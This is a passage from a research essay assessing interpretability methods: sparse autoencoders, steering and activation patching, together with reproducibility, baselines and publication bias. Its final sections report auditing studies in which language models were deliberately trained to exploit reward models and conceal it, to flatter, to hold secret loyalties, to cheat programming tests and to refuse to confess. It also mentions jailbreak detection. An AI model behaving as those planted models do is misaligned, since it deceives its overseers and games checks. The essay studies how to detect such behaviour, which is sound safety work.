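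The studies also disagree about which autoencoders are most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than older autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty, and Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their models, layers, dictionary sizes and ways of choosing settings all differed, and nobody has shown which of these explains the conflicting results. Until someone does, a group that reports consistent features should also report how consistent its features are across seeds in its own training setup, because figures from another setup may not apply.

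The same problem occurs in other branches of machine learning. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested many interpretation methods on tabular data, for instance by checking whether the same variables still came out as important with a new training sample. The interpretations were often less stable than the models' predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable interpretations. Two groups with accurate models therefore have no special reason to expect their interpretations to agree.

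Much less is known about consistency between different language models, which Song and colleagues did not examine. A match between models needs its own control, because a feature that responds to a single word will appear in almost any network given the same text, trained or not. The obvious control is to count the matches between two trained models and subtract the number found between randomised copies of them.

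### When several descriptions fit equally well

Consistent results would be stronger evidence if a network had only one good description. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can determine it, up to differences that don't matter, such as the order of the features in a dictionary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that training a sparse autoencoder yields one sparse description of the activations without establishing that it is the only one. It compares the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. However many people look at them or weigh them, nobody can tell which is which without a magnet.

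Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which a sparse description is unique. If exactly k features are active at a time, the reconstruction is perfect, and no two combinations of k features give the same activations, then any two dictionaries that fit a suitable set of examples must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. The theorem's set contains k × C(n, k)² examples, where n is the size of the dictionary and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from it. For a toy dictionary of 16 features with three active, that is about 940,000 examples. For 16,384 features with ten active, it is more than 10⁷⁰. Fewer may be enough in practice, and the toy autoencoders did very well with 50,000. But for real language models, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, high consistency is only an empirical finding and does not guarantee that the features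 are the true ones.

Suppose a network represents four colours and four shapes, each by its own direction, all at right angles and of length one. An autoencoder could learn these eight features and represent a red square as red plus square. Or it could learn 16 features, one for each combination, and use a single "red square" feature. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is 2λ for two active features of size 1 and only 1.41λ for a single active feature of size √2. If the dictionary is large enough, training will therefore favour the combinations, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

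Every group that uses a large dictionary and this penalty could then find the same 16 features from every seed, even though the network built its activations from eight. Consistent results can therefore still be wrong. The rare-feature direction is a real example, and principal component analysis, an older method, is a simpler one. It gives the same directions every time anyone runs it on the same activations, even if the network's weights are random.

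Now suppose one group's dictionary has only eight features and another's has 16. The two dictionaries may share no features, yet both describe the activations exactly. At most one of them may be the description the network itself uses, but both may be useful for predicting or changing what the network does, so consistency isn't strictly necessary either. Song and colleagues produced a milder case with artificial data. They gave an autoencoder 160 features to describe data made from 80. It recovered the true features very well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but the average between two runs was only 0.77, because each run found the true features and used its spare features differently.

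Real autoencoders appear to have this freedom. Leask and colleagues asked in 2025 whether autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning features that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. According to Paulo and Belrose, a second autoencoder trained on the features of the first could break them down into more specific ones. A feature in a small dictionary may also split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as the base64 feature did for Bricken and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a network uses. Song and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too warn that a consistent dictionary can give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

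When several descriptions fit equally well, researchers need evidence other than fit to choose between them. In the example of the coloured shapes, someone could change the colour direction alone and see whether the network then treats a red square as a blue one in every respect that depends on colour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes an autoencoder that learns from pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts, and provably recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, and neither can a second group that trains on the same pairs.

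## Testing the method against simpler alternatives

When several descriptions of a network fit equally well, one way to choose between them is by their usefulness. If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a language model uses, they should help with tasks outside interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned this way in 2025. Their field had put a great deal of effort into autoencoders without knowing how well they worked, so they looked for a task on which autoencoders would beat or nearly match an existing method.

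Few earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Most judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed activations and how few features it needed to do so, but an autoencoder can score well on both without being useful in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued for testing autoencoders against strong baselines on real tasks where success is hard to fake.

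### Rules for a fair comparison

Researchers can make almost any method look good by choosing tasks after seeing the results, so they should fix the tasks, the score and the treatment of failed runs in advance. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind between a new type of autoencoder and an ordinary one. It used 113 tasks fixed in advance, and a single missing result counted as a failure of the whole run. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The new autoencoder scored slightly lower, by 0.004 (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.007). These rules left the researchers little room to select a more favourable result, though they compared only one pair of autoencoders on a small model.

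The baseline also deserves as much effort as the method. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that probes trained on autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary probes. They had let the autoencoder probe use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, and had treated each dimension of the raw activations in the same way for the baseline. This looks even-handed, but a single dimension of the raw activations needn't mean anything, so its highest value may not be informative. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns two directions, q and v, and computes

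score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where the weights a_t are the softmax of x_t · q.

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and the softmax turns its inputs into positive weights that add up to one. Training therefore fits q to give more weight to the relevant tokens and v to detect the relevant property in them. Autoencoder probes that used the highest activations beat baseline probes on the last token alone in 19.6 per cent of cases, but they won in only 8.7 per cent when the baseline also used the whole text in this way.

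A fair comparison needs separate data for choosing a method and for scoring it. Suppose twenty autoencoders are all exactly as good as the baseline, and chance moves each one's measured AUC by a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the twenty will then appear to beat the baseline by about 0.019 on average. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a quiver of methods, who picks the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new test data. They measured

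gain = test AUC with autoencoder probes in the quiver − test AUC without them.

Which method is better value also depends on how many concepts someone wants to study. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write labelled examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for each concept cost less than a cent in total. An autoencoder costs much more to train, but its owner can then look through thousands of features without labelling any text. A probe is cheaper for someone with one concept in mind, but an autoencoder may be better value for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

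### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 sets of texts to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. The baselines were five standard types of classifier that read Gemma-2-9B's activations. The autoencoder probes read the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the yes and no examples.

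With plenty of balanced data, the imagined practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall than without that option. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help in harder conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn the wrong thing. They tried as few as two training examples, very unbalanced classes and up to half the labels flipped at random. On average, autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

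They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts. It didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Two groups that had read only English examples would both have labelled it as a feature for living rooms.

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety, detecting harmful requests even when users disguise them with jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's safeguards. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals. A linear probe scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Single autoencoder features did much worse. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data well but did distinctly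 worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another test showed part of the reason. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the probe's AUC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on the new ones, so the autoencoder had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for the new requests.

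When negative results converge, they need the same scrutiny as positive ones. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, which relied mainly on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders. A weakness in that collection could have affected both. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests with a Llama model and autoencoders from another group, which makes it less likely that such a weakness explains the results. The researchers were not hoping for failure either. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that "we really wanted SAEs to win!", and Nanda had helped to develop the matryoshka autoencoder.

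Smith and colleagues moved away from basic research on autoencoders because several tests had failed, known flaws had accumulated and the few successes seemed rather niche. They did not treat any one failure as decisive, and they still expected autoencoders to be useful in some situations.

Newer designs have not changed the result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new type of autoencoder outperformed earlier ones on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the same autoencoder only slightly outperformed earlier ones. As of late 2026, the evidence still favours an ordinary probe for someone who knows which concept to detect and has labelled examples of it.

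### Steering with known concepts

Wu and colleagues tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts, which they took from the labels of Gemma Scope features. To score steering, they gave a model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

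score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A response that does nothing but repeat the name of the concept therefore earns little or nothing. For each concept, half of the instructions served to choose the steering strength and the other half to score it.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Does not apply | 0.615 |
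| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Steering vector (difference between averages) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Does not apply |

The detection scores are less damaging to autoencoders than they appear. When Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples instead of the features' existing labels, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the best method. So the autoencoder usually had a suitable feature, but the existing labels often pointed to the wrong one. But counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model, did almost as well.

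The features chosen with labelled examples were better at detection but slightly worse at steering than the others. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some features mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One feature in Gemma responded to the word "primary", but strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing "primary school". Amplifying another, which promoted the word "hair", made the model write a coherent sentence involving hair.

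Arad and colleagues therefore gave each feature an output score. To compute it, they increased the feature's activation while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the words associated with the feature became. Then they steered only with features that scored well. The table shows their results on two layers of Gemma-2-9B, alongside scores that Wu and colleagues reported.

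| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

This is a real improvement, but the filter doesn't explain all of it. On layer 31, about three-quarters of the increase appeared before Arad and colleagues applied the filter. They suggest this happened because their instructions differed from the original ones or because the language model's ratings were unstable. Either could also have changed the baselines' scores, but they took those scores from the earlier study. The filter also removes the concepts that the autoencoder steers badly, while the baselines' averages still cover all the concepts. A fairer test would rerun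 every method on the concepts that remain after filtering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed the problem of poor labels. They matched features with question tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, so a feature that was active on posts tagged "baseball" could take that label. On several of the sites, the features they chose steered about as well as LoRA had in the original test. They tuned the procedure on one layer and then tested it on another that they had not used for tuning.

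Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, however, and remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the new labels were simpler for the model to understand. If so, LoRA might have improved too, but its score came from the earlier study, which used the old labels. Their results show that autoencoders can steer much better than Wu and colleagues found, but not that they match LoRA.

Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting can be an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting is still the right baseline for testing whether steering is useful, because someone who wants a poem about baseball can ask for one. A test of whether a feature affects the output should instead compare it with other features, and the features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected did steer better than random ones.

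Researchers are still working out how to choose which autoencoder features to use for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. It recommends adding features that point in a similar direction to a probe, since one concept may have split into several features. This may well work, but training the probe takes labelled examples, and autoencoders were appealing partly because they didn't need any.

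### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept most of the negative results but argue that they come from testing autoencoders on the wrong tasks. Detecting or steering a concept requires someone to name it first. Autoencoders may be more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, because they produce a long list of candidates to search.

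One of their examples is finding what makes people click on a news headline. Researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. They treated each description as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Movva led that work, so it is not independent support for the position, but it did compare the method with baselines.

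In another example, a language model wrote a line ending in "grab it" and then a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, researchers found that a feature for rabbits was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that interpretation. The researchers could have found the same thing with a probe for rabbits, but only if they had thought to look for rabbits.

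Peng and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difference. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so it can't add information, and it usually loses some. This puts it at a disadvantage in detection. In discovery, people can check a concept the autoencoder suggests without using the autoencoder again, by labeling headlines for the concept themselves and seeing whether it predicts clicks. A misleading feature then wastes their time but doesn't have to lead them to a false conclusion.

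The argument about lost information is incomplete. A probe trained on few examples might do better with less information if the features organised it well, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues tested small datasets. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures with known concepts may be temporary, and they mention encouraging results with such concepts, especially where cost matters.

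When a method reveals a problem in a dataset, it also matters whether a simpler method could have revealed it. A feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless requests in their training data contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks, so they corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem without the feature. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise used features to find many doubtful labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but then found that an ordinary probe could identify the same problem.

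That comparison may overstate how well the ordinary probe works, because the researchers already knew what there was to find. Showing that a method could have found a known problem is much easier than using it to discover the problem. A fair test would give each method to people who don't know the answer and record what they find and how long it takes.

### Did agreement predict the success of matryoshka autoencoders?

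The matryoshka autoencoder is a useful case because the two groups that invented it wanted to fix a specific flaw, feature absorption. In a later joint study, Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption with a task about the first letters of words. They trained a probe to find where the model represents each letter, matched it to autoencoder features, and counted how often those features failed because a more specific one had taken over. The table compares the matryoshka autoencoder with BatchTopK, an otherwise similar design without nesting, both with an average of 40 active features per token.

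| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 70% | 72% |
| Training time | About 50% more | Baseline |

The matryoshka autoencoder also did better at probing with a single feature across 35 tasks. In a test of concept removal, the researchers trained a classifier on biased data in which, for example, nurses were always women. They then switched off the features for gender and checked whether the classifier got better at recognising professions. They also tested whether switching off the features for one concept affected other concepts. The matryoshka autoencoder clearly beat the other designs on both tests. Its features were about as easy to label as BatchTopK's.

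These are large gains for a small loss in reconstruction, but every comparison was with another autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types, including the matryoshka design, and found that newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEBench, which supplied the tests for the joint study, shares two authors with it, Karvonen and Nanda. That doesn't invalidate the results, but a test from people with no stake in either would be stronger evidence. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts the gains but reports that nesting does not fully solve the problems of autoencoders. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data, the matryoshka design was among those that recovered less than a tenth of the true features.

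The groups' agreement on the design was a good sign that the method would reduce absorption, but the second group had already seen absorption fall in Gemma when it learned of the first group's work. Someone who had read only the second group's experiment could have made the same prediction, so the agreement added little evidence. It also gave no particular reason to expect better concept removal, and it didn't show that the method would beat an ordinary probe.

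### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Steering vectors did better than autoencoder features in tests by Wu and colleagues, but they were far from reliable. On Gemma-2-9B, their average score was 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Stronger vectors made the model follow its instructions less well, so reporting only how often the concept appears can make steering look much better than it is.

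Their results also show why agreement between detectors is poor evidence that their directions work for steering. A linear probe and a steering vector detected concepts almost equally well (0.940 and 0.942), but when the researchers used each to steer the model, the probe's direction scored less than half as high as the steering vector. Two groups could therefore find directions that agree on nearly every text but change the model's behaviour differently.

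Strong interventions can push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage". If a strong intervention makes a model start repeating "school", the effect is real, but it doesn't show how the model normally uses the feature.

Activation patching can mislead in a similar way, even when the change is small. Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the text mentions Paris and −1 if it mentions Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second determines the output but is always 0. The output therefore doesn't depend on the city, and patching the whole layer from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) has no effect.

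Now suppose a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The Paris text has a value of 1/√2 along it and the Rome text has −1/√2, so the patch subtracts (1, 1). This turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The output changes because the patch has moved information about the city, which the network doesn't use, into a normally dormant pathway. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to represent cities.

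Searching for the most effective direction makes this mistake more likely. When the direction is at an angle θ to the first number, the size of the change in the output is |sin 2θ|, which is largest at 45 degrees. Any group that searched this way would find the misleading diagonal, and other groups would confirm it. Patching the whole layer as well is an easy check. If patching part of the layer has a large effect and patching the whole layer has none, the result needs another explanation before anyone treats it as the network's mechanism.

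### What losing to a baseline shows

The table sorts these results by the four claims people may mean when they say a method works. It omits the randomised controls in the previous section, which are relevant to the trained-network claim.

| Claim | Sparse autoencoders | Steering vectors | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Losses to ordinary probes recur in two model families; better steering recurs, but scores vary between studies | They outscored autoencoder features on all four layers that Wu and colleagues tested | A misleading effect can be perfectly reproducible |
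| Trained network | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| Causal | Some features steer, and careful selection helps | They change the output, with side effects | A patch shows an effect, but perhaps not the usual mechanism |
| Usefulness | Weak for detection, below prompting for steering, promising for discovery | Strong for detection, well below prompting for steering | No comparison on a practical task |

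Defenders of autoencoders can fairly object that losing to a probe doesn't show the features are unreal. The probe is trained on labelled examples and can combine information from the whole layer, so it might beat even a perfect list of the network's concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues make this point themselves. Smith and colleagues add that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model, or may depend on what the people who labelled the data considered harmful.

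An example with invented numbers shows how much a loss to a probe should count against an autoencoder's features. Suppose that autoencoders would beat a good probe on 20 per cent of tasks if their features were real, and on 5 per cent if they weren't. A loss is about 1.2 times as likely (0.95/0.80) if the features aren't real as if they are. Someone who began with a 50 per cent belief in the features should lower it only to 46 per cent after one loss. Ten independent losses would lower it to 15 per cent, but losses on ten tasks that use the same autoencoders are not independent.

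Losing to a simpler method is much stronger evidence against the claim that the autoencoder is useful. If a probe detects harmful requests better and with fewer resources, then the autoencoder is not the best tool for that task, whether or not its features are real. The fact that two groups invented the autoencoder doesn't rebut this, because neither group tested it against a probe on that task. Anyone who cites their agreement as evidence of usefulness needs such a test too.

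### Why these cases don't give a success rate

The share of these methods that turned out to be useful is an unreliable estimate of the chance that the next convergence will succeed. These methods are well known because many researchers adopted them, and researchers tested them so thoroughly because so much depended on them. A method that two groups invented and soon abandoned would probably not be counted. The cases are also related, since the matryoshka autoencoder is a modification of the sparse autoencoder, and few of the outcomes are simply successes or failures.

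Even a random sample of four methods would show very little. If one had succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from under 1 to about 81 per cent. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list convergences as they happened, before anyone knew which methods would work, and decide in advance what would count as success.

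## Counting unreported failures and arranging blind tests

Smith, Kantamneni and their colleagues published their disappointing results, but a group that tries a method and fails often publishes nothing. Merton noticed the same gap in the record of discoveries. When several scientists make the same discovery independently, we know who they are, but usually not how many others worked on the problem without solving it. That missing number can determine whether several successes with an interpretability method are evidence that it works.

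Suppose a working method passes a fairly strict test 60 per cent of the time, a useless one passes 10 per cent of the time, and a reader has seen three independent successes. If only three groups tried, the chance of a useless method passing all three times would be 0.1 per cent. If thirty groups tried, the chance of it passing at least three times would be 59 per cent.

| What happened | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the method works, starting from 30% |
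|---|---|---|
| Three groups tried and all succeeded | 216 | 99% |
| Ten tried and three succeeded | 0.74 | 24% |
| Thirty tried and at least three succeeded | 1.7 | 42% |
| Thirty tried and exactly three succeeded | Less than one in ten million | Almost zero |

Seven unreported failures are therefore enough to cancel three successes. If thirty groups tried a working method, about 18 should succeed, so a reader who knew that 27 had failed could practically rule out that the method works. But a reader who has only come across three successes, and doesn't know whether there were others, should hardly change their mind.

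### What goes unpublished

Nobody seems to have counted the failed attempts in interpretability, so the best figures come from other fields. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim, examined research that uses machine learning to solve differential equations. Of 232 abstracts that described results as good or bad, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. They also reviewed 82 articles on fluid-related equations. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93 per cent of these articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak baselines.

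Psychology offers something closer to a controlled comparison. Some journals accept registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and methods and the journal publishes the study whatever the results. In 2021 Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96 per cent of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44 per cent of 71 registered reports. If both kinds of paper tested equally promising ideas, every 100 positive results in ordinary papers should have come with about 127 negative ones, but only about four appeared.

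That estimate of the missing failures is probably too high. Researchers may save registered reports for ideas they doubt, and in an ordinary paper they can sometimes turn a failure into a success by changing the analysis. Still, assuming that no failures are missing would be much less accurate.

Machine-learning researchers have known about the problem for years. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) notes that it is hard to tell how much publication bias comes from researchers who don't submit their failures and how much from editors who don't want them. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions one outlet for such results, a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" at a leading conference. Such a workshop helps only with failures that someone writes up.

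Even a published failure can be easy to miss. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried five interpretability methods on models with planted behaviours. They found little valid signal from sparse autoencoders, so they openly put those results in an appendix and based the main comparison on the other four methods. Someone counting successes and failures from the main results would miss this failure. Unreported results can also be favourable, as with the group that confirmed Huben's findings about OthelloGPT but never wrote up its work.

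Fashion makes successes even harder to count, because it affects how many groups try a method. A study from an influential laboratory or a free collection of autoencoders such as Gemma Scope can lead many groups to start using the same method at once. A training programme can steer newcomers towards the problems its mentors like. Funding may have the same effect, since *HARK Side of Deep Learning* notes that reviewers tend to prefer proposals that build on encouraging earlier results.

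If fifty groups try a fashionable but useless method and five try an unfashionable one that works, the test described above will produce about five successes for the useless method and three for the working one, so someone who counted favourable papers would choose the useless method.

### Many teams, one question

One remedy is to recruit the teams before anyone knows the result and publish what all of them find. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Each team chose its own analysis and worked separately. The teams then reviewed one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own analyses before they saw any other team's estimate.

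The final estimates, as odds ratios (where 1 means no difference), ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Much of that range came from the two highest estimates, which were very imprecise; the other 27 lay between 0.89 and 1.71. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their peers' ratings of the analyses explained much of the variation in the estimates.

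If only three of those teams, chosen at random, had published, there would have been a 31 per cent chance that all three reported a significant effect. Readers would then have seen three teams agree, with no way of knowing that nine others had found no significant effect.

In a larger project, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of the teams reported a significant result. For five others, between 21 and 37 per cent did. For each of the remaining three, only four of the 70 teams (5.7 per cent) did.

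If only those four teams had published, then even without any copying or cheating, readers would have seen four separate groups use four different analyses and agree on an effect that 66 others had failed to find.

Some teams also made the same mistake independently. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced brain maps that tended to be high where most other teams' maps were low. Four of the seven had not properly separated the brain's response to a possible gain from its response to the task as a whole.

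Many of the other teams had similar maps but reached different conclusions because they differed on which activity counted as significant and exactly where each region began and ended. When the organisers pooled the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Interpretability groups that compare only their conclusions, such as whether a feature exists, could likewise miss agreement or disagreement in the underlying scores.

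The organisers also ran markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would report a significant result. The traders, including those who had analysed the data themselves, overestimated the number. Experts' guesses about how much teams will agree are therefore a poor substitute for measuring agreement.

In both projects, everyone used the same data. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, let teams design the experiments as well, which is closer to what happens when groups converge on an interpretability method. Fifteen teams designed studies of the same five psychological hypotheses, and the organisers randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the different versions. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range, the effects ran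 from d = −0.37 to 0.26.

The teams' skill at designing materials explained almost none of this variation. When they combined all the results, Landy and colleagues found support for two of the five hypotheses. A reader who had seen only one or two of the designs could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about any of the hypotheses.

The organisers of such projects may have picked questions on which they expected analysts to differ. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) avoided this in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. For each study, at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind one claim. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74 per cent led to the same conclusion and 2 per cent led to the opposite one.

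All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If every claim had been equally fragile and the analysts had erred independently, they would all have agreed with it for at most 22 per cent of the claims (0.736⁵). So some claims are more robust than others, and agreement helps to identify them when every analyst reports. However, the analysts had seen the original studies, which may have drawn some of them towards the original answer.

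Better practice might also narrow the spread. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) identifies three avoidable pitfalls that contributed to the spread in earlier projects.

Readers know of two favourable sparse autoencoder studies from 2023, but they don't know what range of results other competent teams would have obtained. Nobody recruited thirty teams, gave them a language model and asked each to report whether its autoencoder found features that the model used.

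### Searching for a planted answer

Many-team projects measure how much analysts disagree, but they can't show who is right when nobody knows the true answer. Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking others to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test that they called an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

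The agreement of those three teams is stronger evidence than usual because the organisers knew that the answer was correct, but it is still weak evidence for any one method. The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and access to the training data may have mattered more than any of these techniques. With four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The same people also cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

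A larger set of models with known answers would let researchers estimate the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. Suppose teams using some method report a secret loyalty in 14 of 20 models that have one and in 2 of 20 that don't. Such a report is 0.7/0.1 = 7 times as likely when a model has a secret loyalty as when it doesn't. A benchmark with only planted behaviours can measure only the first probability, because the second requires models with nothing planted.

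When the answers are known, evaluators can also measure whether teams err together. Suppose two teams each raise false alarms on 10 of 100 clean models. If their errors are independent, their false alarms should overlap on about one model. An overlap of six would clearly show that their errors are correlated.

Researchers had built simpler tests of this kind before the auditing game. In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in image classifiers and tried 16 saliency methods on them. The methods often failed to identify a trojan even on images that contained its trigger. That year researchers at Google DeepMind released Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights. Anyone who looks for a circuit in such a network can check their findings against the program.

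In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the auditing game to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of a Llama model. For each behaviour, they used two methods to plant it and two to train the model not to confess. An AI agent replaced the human teams, so the game could be repeated with different tools. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

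| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and the model's continuations of raw text, with a second AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation and replies whose opening words the agent can set, with a second AI writing many prompts | 51.6% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent identified this in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with autoencoder features, 14 with activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations), and 15 with either of the last two tools in the table. If two teams had each found the bias with a different interpretability method, both would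 have been right, but their agreement would not have shown that those methods were necessary.

A method can also fail because of its user. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a newer agent might make better use of the same evidence.

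The scores are hit rates, so they don't penalise wrong guesses, even though false leads were a problem. When the agent used the steering vector for honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training. Researchers usually plant it by training a finished model on a small set of examples, all about the same thing, which can leave unusually clear traces. In *AuditBench*, the agent's average success rate was 51 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22 per cent on the hardest. On models given the more effective training not to confess, interpretability tools did slightly worse on average than conversation alone.

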